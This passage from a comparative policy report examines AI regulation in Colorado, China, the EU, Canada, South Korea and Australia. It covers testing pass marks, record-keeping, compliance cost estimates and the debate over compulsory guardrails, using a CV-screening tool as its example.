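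However, the law doesn't require anyone to test a tool or have an outsider assess it. This weakens the duty to disclose "known limitations". A developer that never tests its tool on people with foreign degrees won't know that the tool undervalues them, and so has nothing to disclose. A developer that does test has to tell its customers about flaws that a less careful competitor can honestly omit. Legislators could correct this by requiring developers to disclose which groups they have tested their tools on, which would make the gaps visible without prescribing any test.

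Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, and Colorado's consumer law counts each affected consumer separately. An employer that failed to notify 1,500 rejected applicants could in theory owe $30 million. But the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix the violation if it can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030.

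The legislature also gave the state's Department of Law only $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York City's experience suggests that a team this small will learn about companies mostly through complaints. Rejected applicants in Colorado should at least receive a notice that alerts them to a possible reason to complain.

The start date is still somewhat uncertain. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that his office must adopt detailed rules before 1 January. An interim draft of 6 October kept that date and promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".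 Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the promise isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The complaint is partly fair, because companies can't design notices around rules that arrive weeks before the deadline. But the statute has been public since May, and a developer can start keeping version histories without further instructions.

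### China: numerical pass marks

China regulates AI through several measures rather than one act. The most relevant is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not those that only develop or use it internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The administration had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

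A technical standard specifies what the assessment must show. Regulators first published it as guidance in February 2024, and an updated version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies use it to prepare their filings. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. An item of training data or an answer fails if it contains any of these risks.

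| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

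Political control is a main purpose of these tests. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system and history, so that a provider can't block the whole subject. A democracy would not want to copy the list of risks, but the form of the test has real strengths and could be used with different content.

The minimum sample sizes rule out tests on too few cases. With 1,000 questions, a service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one at 92% would pass about 99% of the time. The last two pass marks limit opposite errors. A model that refused everything would meet the first of these and fail the second, just as a CV tool that shortlisted everyone would have perfect recall and poor precision.

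However, a single overall mark can hide serious failures. If a company spread its 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, its model could fail every question on three of them and still score just over 90%. An answer that helps someone commit a crime counts the same as a mildly insulting one. The company also writes its own question bank, so it could choose easy questions or train the model on the test questions. The standard requires monthly updates to the bank, which reduce this problem but don't remove it.

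The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy, and guardrail 4 requires "specific, objective and measurable" metrics. Both avoid these faults by letting each company set the numbers, but this makes companies less consistent with each other. A regulator could combine the approaches by fixing the minimum sample and the method, and setting a separate default limit for each serious risk.

The provider may run the assessment itself or hire a third party. It then submits the report, its test questions and information on its training data to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which reviews the file and tests the service before passing the case to the national office. After launch, the provider must act on illegal content, report it, and repeat the assessment after important updates. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six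 months, the same minimum the EU sets for AI logs.

Penalties come mainly from other statutes. The heaviest, under the Personal Information Protection Law, is a fine of 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Where no other law applies, the authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. Suspension may matter more than the fine to a company whose business is a chatbot.

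### The regimes side by side

The table covers the EU's rules for high-risk systems, not its separate rules for general-purpose models. The Korean row concerns high-impact systems.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Testing | Monitoring | Records | Compulsory outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2024 guardrails | Shelved | By the developer, against measurable metrics | Continuous | Kept over the lifecycle, handed over on request | Undecided | Not set |
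| Australia, 2026 frontier plan | Announced, not law | Risk assessment by the company | Security controls at every stage, incident reports | Safety framework published | Independent evaluation | "Significant", no figure yet |
| EU AI Act | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | By the provider, with thresholds set in advance | Under a written plan | Documents 10 years, logs 6 months, handed over on request | For some biometric systems and most regulated products | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
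| Canada, AIDA | Lapsed | By the company, including of its safeguards | Required | Handed over on request | Only if the minister suspected a breach | C$25 million or 5% of revenue |
| South Korea | In force, enforcement mostly deferred | No set method | Through risk management | Kept 5 years | None | 30 million won |
| Colorado | Starts 1 January 2027 | None | None required, but developers must supply instructions | Kept 3 years | None | $20,000 per violation |
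| China, public generative AI | In force | By the company or a contractor, with fixed pass marks | Repeat assessment after important updates | Submitted before launch | Review and tests by the regulator | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

In every regime that requires testing, the developer does most of it or chooses who does. That is hard to avoid, because only the developer can test a system throughout its development. The laws differ more in how much freedom they give the developer. In China it has to meet a published threshold, in the EU it has to set its own threshold beforehand, and in South Korea it might comply with the text of the law without calculating an error rate.

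Of these regimes, only China's has a regulator routinely test products before the public can use them. Australia's 2026 plan might come close for frontier AI companies. According to So, its six standards include independent assessment of models and a duty to adapt as the rules change with the technology. But companies only have to "permit" assessment, so it is unclear whether it must happen before release and who pays for it. No regime in the table definitely requires an outside assessment of an ordinary CV tool before sale. Only Australia's 2024 proposal might have done so, if the government had chosen third parties as assessors.

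How a country handles records may matter as much as the tests it requires. Chinese providers must send their files to the authority, which therefore knows which services exist and can compare them. Under the EU, Canadian and Australian texts, companies keep their files and hand them over only when asked. This leaves the authority with less to read, but the authority needs a reason to ask, and a company that has written nothing may never be caught. The EU reduces this problem by requiring providers to register most listed systems.

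Routine submission protects people only if officials read the files, and they would have two million pages to read if 10,000 companies each sent in a 200-page file. A reasonable compromise for high-risk systems would be a short compulsory submission giving the version, purpose, sample sizes and error rates by group, while the company keeps the full file. An authority could search a database of these summaries for missing companies and unusual results, then request the full files of those that stand out.

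### One file for several countries

The Australian department wanted its guardrails to be compatible with foreign laws so that exporters wouldn't have to do the same work twice. The EU's technical documentation is the best starting point for the Melbourne company because it is the most detailed. It would also have met nearly all of guardrail 9 and would supply much of what South Korea and Colorado require.

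Keeping each version's documents for ten years, as the EU requires, also meets South Korea's five-year requirement and Colorado's three-year requirement for developers. For Colorado, the company would mainly add a plain summary for employers and a procedure for announcing updates. For South Korea, it would add a translation and an explanation of the main criteria behind a score.

The company can reuse its documents in other countries more easily than its test results. Its tests on applicants in Germany and Australia provide little evidence of how the tool reads Korean CVs or ranks Korean universities. To get the same assurance in Australia, Germany, Colorado and South Korea, it would need 566 qualified applicants from each of two groups in each place, or 4,528 people in total. The relevant groups also differ from place to place. A New York audit compares sexes and American racial categories,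 while the Munich complaint concerned foreign degrees.

The company can save some work by storing each test decision separately instead of only the final percentages. It could then use the same decisions to calculate error rates for its EU file and selection rates for an American customer, if the test included a realistic mix of applicants. But once it has deleted ethnic data, as the EU's rule on correcting bias requires, it can't recalculate the totals for another country's categories.

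The tool needs a different log retention period in each market. For three years after a decision, a Denver employer has to keep the records that prove its compliance. A Munich employer that kept every rejected applicant's data for that long might breach EU data protection law unless it could justify the period. The tool should let employers set the retention period, with a default for each country.

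The same update can also have different legal consequences in different jurisdictions. Suppose the company retrains the model and the scores change noticeably. In Colorado this is likely to be a "material update", so the company must notify its customers. In the EU the update needs no new assessment if the first assessment accounted for the change. In China, a retrained public chatbot might need another security assessment. The company can record the update for all three in a single changelog, but it has to check each jurisdiction's rule before release.

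What a company learns from testing in one country can also affect what it must disclose in another. If a test for the EU file reveals that the tool undervalues foreign degrees, the company then knows of that limitation and would have to disclose it in Colorado if it affects the version sold there. A company with one shared file therefore can't honestly give employers in Denver a more favorable account of the tool than it gives the authorities in Munich.

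This plan works least well in China. A tool that scores CVs for employers isn't a public generative service, so the 31 risks and the pass marks wouldn't apply. An employer in Shanghai would instead have to assess the impact on personal information before using the tool for automated decisions, and keep that assessment for at least three years. If the company added a public chatbot that advised applicants, it might need to file, and almost nothing in its EU documentation would help with the required question banks. It would be easier to build the chatbot on a model that has already been filed, because Chinese authorities have a simpler registration for services that call such a model directly.

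Even within the United States, a single set of records isn't enough to determine which laws apply. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they cover only businesses subject to the state's privacy law. The same tool could therefore be regulated at a large employer in Los Angeles and a small one in Denver, but not at a small one in Los Angeles.

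The company can reuse its evidence in other countries, but authorities there don't have to accept a decision made elsewhere. Its EU declaration of conformity has no legal effect in Seoul or Denver, and a New York employer would still need an independent bias audit every year, however good the German test results were. International standards could give assessors a common format for logs and test reports, so that the company wouldn't have to write down the same facts several times. Each authority would still decide for itself whether a 5-point gap between two groups was acceptable.

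## What the duties cost and whether they should be compulsory

The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the burden on companies was proving "heavier than expected", according to the text of the amending law published by the Council of the European Union. Australia's Productivity Commission was also worried about unnecessary burdens when it recommended pausing the guardrails. But nobody has yet measured the cost, because few companies have had to comply with duties like these. The published figures are forecasts that range from about €10,000 for one system to €600,000 for one company, mainly because they count different things.

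### The reported €40,400

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a compliance cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. It attributes the range to the European Commission but doesn't name a document. The range covers only the extra cost for systems that already have to follow product-safety and quality-management rules, such as AI in medical devices. Other companies would pay more because they have fewer existing procedures to build on. The Melbourne company is one of them, so €40,400 could be too low for its CV-screening tool.

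The range that Mills reports is also higher than the estimate in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to postpone the duties. The Commission concedes that there are no reliable calculations of compliance costs, since most of the Act did not yet apply. It uses its 2021 impact assessment instead, which put the cost at no more than about €10,000 for a provider that follows standard business procedures. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. The highest total, €17,500, is below the bottom of Mills's range. That range is safer to treat as a press figure than as an official estimate until somebody identifies the calculation behind it.

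The €10,000 seems to leave little for testing, since the 2021 assessment put documentation and the provision of information alone at about €8,000. To test its CV tool, the Melbourne company needs 566 qualified applicants from each of two groups. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, recruiters must read 4,528 CVs to find them. At two minutes per CV and €40 an hour, a rate the Commission uses for such work, that takes 151 hours and costs about €6,000. A company that retrained its tool every three months and tested each version on new applicants would spend about €24,000 a year on reading alone.

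### The argument over quality management

The largest disagreement is about the quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and corrects its products. The AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one.

A study supporting the 2021 assessment estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or 17% of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. The estimate covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Mueller then gave much higher figures in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They included a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company with one high-risk system.

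CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the study, replied that Mueller's figure was too high. It had estimated that a completely new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and only a company without an existing system would pay the full amount. The top of that range plus the first year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so Mueller's figure seems to be the worst case for a company starting from nothing rather than a typical cost.

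The Commission left the cost of quality management systems out of its assessment. Its staff said that most companies making AI already had such a system, so including the cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That is plausible for makers of medical devices, but a start-up selling recruitment software may not have one. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, warn readers not to treat the study and the Commission's assessment as one source, because the Commission excluded some of the study's costs.

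The consultancy Intellera (2022) objected that the study assumed every company breaks even and did not distinguish companies that provide AI from those that use it. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022) that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Doubling that share would roughly double the cost to the whole economy, though the share does not affect what the Melbourne company pays.

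The highest figures come from industry. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article, puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. One of its sources, a German AI Association study, includes more than €200,000 for certification. The CV tool wouldn't need this certification, because its developer may carry out the EU conformity assessment itself.

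### Spreading the cost

A developer pays most of these costs once per product, however many customers it has, while each employer pays for its own monitoring.

| Cost | Per customer, with 200 customers | Per customer, with two customers |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the range that Mills reports, €40,400 | €202 | €20,200 |
| New quality management system in its first year, at the top of CEPS's range, €401,400 | €2,007 | €200,700 |
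| Each employer's monthly review of rejected CVs, per year | €4,800 | €4,800 |

If all 200 customers were as large as the Sydney employer, the tool would score 4.8 million applications a year, and €40,400 would add less than one cent to the cost of each. With two such customers, it would add 84 cents.

The last row is based on each employer's recruiters spending ten hours a month rereading 300 rejected CVs, as in the earlier monitoring example, at €40 an hour. No law requires this review. If all 200 employers did it, they would together spend €960,000 a year, far more than the developer. The Commission's €10,000 estimate leaves out this cost because it is for providers.

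Whether that is expensive depends on how many errors it prevents. In the monitoring example, the tool wrongly rejected about 60 qualified people a month at one employer, or 720 a year. If testing and monitoring prevented a tenth of those errors, 14,400 more qualified people would be shortlisted across the 200 employers, at a cost of about €69 per person. With two employers, the cost would be about €347 per person. The one-tenth is a guess, and not everyone shortlisted would be hired. But a government would need a comparison like this, with measured values, to judge whether the duties are worth their cost.

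For small companies, uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle than cost. When the Commission asked a panel of small and medium-sized companies about difficulties with the Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules, and only 12% named a lack of resources. But most of the duties did not yet apply, so complaints about resources may become more common.

Simplified documentation would bring modest relief. The Commission expects it to save a small mid-cap about €2,000 per system and thinks 1,250 of these companies will benefit. But the Commission also assumes that 41% of the EU's 38,000 small mid-caps use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that a tenth of those developers are covered, which gives only about 520 companies.

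A government could save developers more money by paying for a shared set of job applications for testing recruitment software, so that each developer doesn't have to collect its own. The government would have to keep the set secret and run the tests itself, because developers could otherwise train their tools on it.

### Whether the EU's postponement fixed anything

The Commission estimated that matching the duties' start date to the arrival of standards would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year, because complying without standards costs more. It surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early and, from 44 responses, derived an average cost increase of 34%.

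That average is weak evidence. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% a rise of 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The Commission doesn't show its calculation, but the result is 34% if the first group counts as 80%, the next two count at their midpoints, and everyone who gave no figure counts as zero:

0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

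Excluding respondents who gave no figure would raise the average to about 57%. The exact percentages fit either 15 or 30 respondents, so as few as nine companies may have given figures.

The Commission accepted that a delay would postpone the benefits for people's fundamental rights, but did not quantify them. It considered the delay proportionate because the rules might otherwise be unworkable or extremely costly. Consumer associations and other non-governmental organisations had opposed a delay, arguing that companies might stop investing in compliance.

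Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments from the opposite position, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

Raposo seems right that the delay mostly provided more time, whatever the merits of the requirements themselves. The delay will have been useful if the standards arrive well before December 2027. But the European standards bodies had already missed a deadline of 31 August 2025, and the new start dates are fixed, so the standards could again come too late for companies. The delay has also given companies sixteen more months to put exempt systems on the market under the transitional rules, a drawback that the Commission's savings figures don't include.

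Companies that wait for the final guidelines before acting may not save much. In CFOtech UK, the consultancy ADC warns that they may have to rework their systems and change suppliers later, at greater cost. ADC has a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning is sound for record-keeping, because a company can't go back and log what it didn't record at the time.

### The case against general compulsion

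The Productivity Commission recommended in August 2025 that the Australian government pause the guardrails until it had reviewed existing law for gaps. The Commission would accept AI-specific rules only for harms that existing laws couldn't deal with, even after amendments that apply to any technology. Business groups made similar arguments and pointed to the burden on small companies.

This argument is convincing in fields such as medical devices, where a second set of duties could add cost without adding much protection. Using a biased CV tool can also already be illegal, because an employer that unlawfully discriminates is liable whether a person or a program ranked the applicants.

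The OAIC supported the guardrails but agreed with part of this argument. It told the department that the gaps in existing law were "still not well understood" and that regulators needed time to work out how their laws apply to AI. It suggested strengthening those laws before enforcing the guardrails, and considering a separate AI regulator only later. Meanwhile, some of the guardrails could go into binding codes under the Privacy Act. These codes can spell out what general privacy duties mean in a particular field.

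A review of existing statutes can identify missing duties, but it can't establish how often CV-screening tools reject qualified people. Only the companies could supply that information, and many have no obligation to collect it. If the government waits for evidence of harm before it requires any records, it may wait indefinitely. It could start by requiring logs, which are cheap to store and would help it decide whether the more expensive duties are justified.

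### The case for it

In a submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Daniel Angus and twelve other academics agreed that most existing laws act only after harm has occurred. They wanted an AI Act whose details the government could update through binding instruments, without passing a new law each time. Public bodies could start immediately and face stricter duties. Starting with them would let the government learn what the duties cost before imposing them on private companies.

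In *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues also supported compulsory guardrails, but preferred framework legislation. They doubted that preventive rules would be enough to deal with bias, surveillance or digital exclusion. This is a reason to keep the remedies that apply after harm alongside testing.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, whose co-director Edward Santow sat on the government's expert group, took no view on whether the overall mix of reforms was desirable. Its submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources assumed that the guardrails would go ahead and proposed ways to make them workable:

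- Organisations would have to take "reasonable steps" to comply.
- Small and medium-sized companies would get practical guidance and support.
- A company could ask an independent authority to review its own decision on whether a system is high-risk.
- The law would presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects, unless they prove otherwise.

A "reasonable steps" duty answers part of the objection about small companies, because a regulator could expect less of a company with 40 employees than of a bank. But the phrase is vague, and the EU's small companies complained more about uncertainty than about resources. The right to an official review would therefore matter to them at least as much as a less demanding duty.

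The presumption of liability could achieve some of the aims of a testing duty. If the Sydney employer expected to be held liable for the tool's mistakes, it would have a strong reason to demand test results from the Melbourne company. However, this works only if rejected applicants realise they have a claim.

The best-known evidence that voluntary practice lags is the Responsible AI Index, a 2024 survey of 413 executives commissioned by the National AI Centre. 78% of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were doing so by the index's own measure, which scored the executives' answers against 38 practices.

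With that many respondents, chance could move the 29% by only four or five points. A more serious limitation is that the index relies on what executives reported, and nobody inspected a test report or a log. Executives probably overstate their good practices more often than they understate them, so the true figure could be even lower. But a business that uses AI only to plan deliveries may not need many of the 38 practices, and a low score there does not mean that anyone is at risk. The usual summaries of the finding also do not make clear whether the 29% is a share of all businesses or only of the confident 78%. If it is a share of the confident 78%, about 23% of all businesses were both confident and right.

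The gap is wide enough to suggest that companies are poor judges of their own practice, which is a reason not to rely on their assurances. But it doesn't show that compulsory duties would close the gap. The survey predates the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so it can't show whether better guidance would have helped. New York City made audits compulsory, but few reports were published and the city did little to enforce the requirement.

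### Hiring and credit under a frontier-only law

Australia's November 2026 plan for frontier AI companies avoids most of the objections about cost, because these companies are few and mostly large. But it would leave AI used in hiring and credit largely to existing law.

Federal law forbids discrimination in hiring on grounds that include sex, race, disability and age, including through requirements that look neutral but unreasonably disadvantage one group. Some preventive duties already exist. Since December 2022 the Sex Discrimination Act has required employers to take reasonable and proportionate measures to eliminate sex discrimination at work. But that duty doesn't specify any test of software, and it applies to the Sydney employer, not to the Melbourne company as the tool's developer.

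An applicant who suspects indirect discrimination generally has to show that a requirement disadvantages her group. To show this about a hiring tool, she would need its results for many other applicants, which the employer may never have calculated.

Australian privacy law will give a rejected applicant slightly more information. From 10 December 2026, organisations must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decision that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. But a general description won't explain why the tool rejected a particular applicant, and most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

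Credit has stronger rules. Consumer lenders need a licence, must make reasonable inquiries about a borrower's finances, and may not make unsuitable loans. Banks must also manage their technology and data risks under prudential standards, which gives them a reason to test and document their models.

These rules mainly protect borrowers from loans they can't afford, and banks from losses. A model can wrongly refuse creditworthy people from one group without causing either harm. A lender that refuses someone because of information in a credit report has to tell them so, but it doesn't have to calculate how often it wrongly refuses people from different groups. Discrimination law also applies, but the same problem of evidence arises.

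The gap is still narrower in credit than in hiring, because a regulator licenses lenders and can ask how they make decisions, while a recruitment software company in Australia needs no comparable licence. If the government adds testing and record-keeping duties one sector at a time, hiring would be a better place to start than credit.
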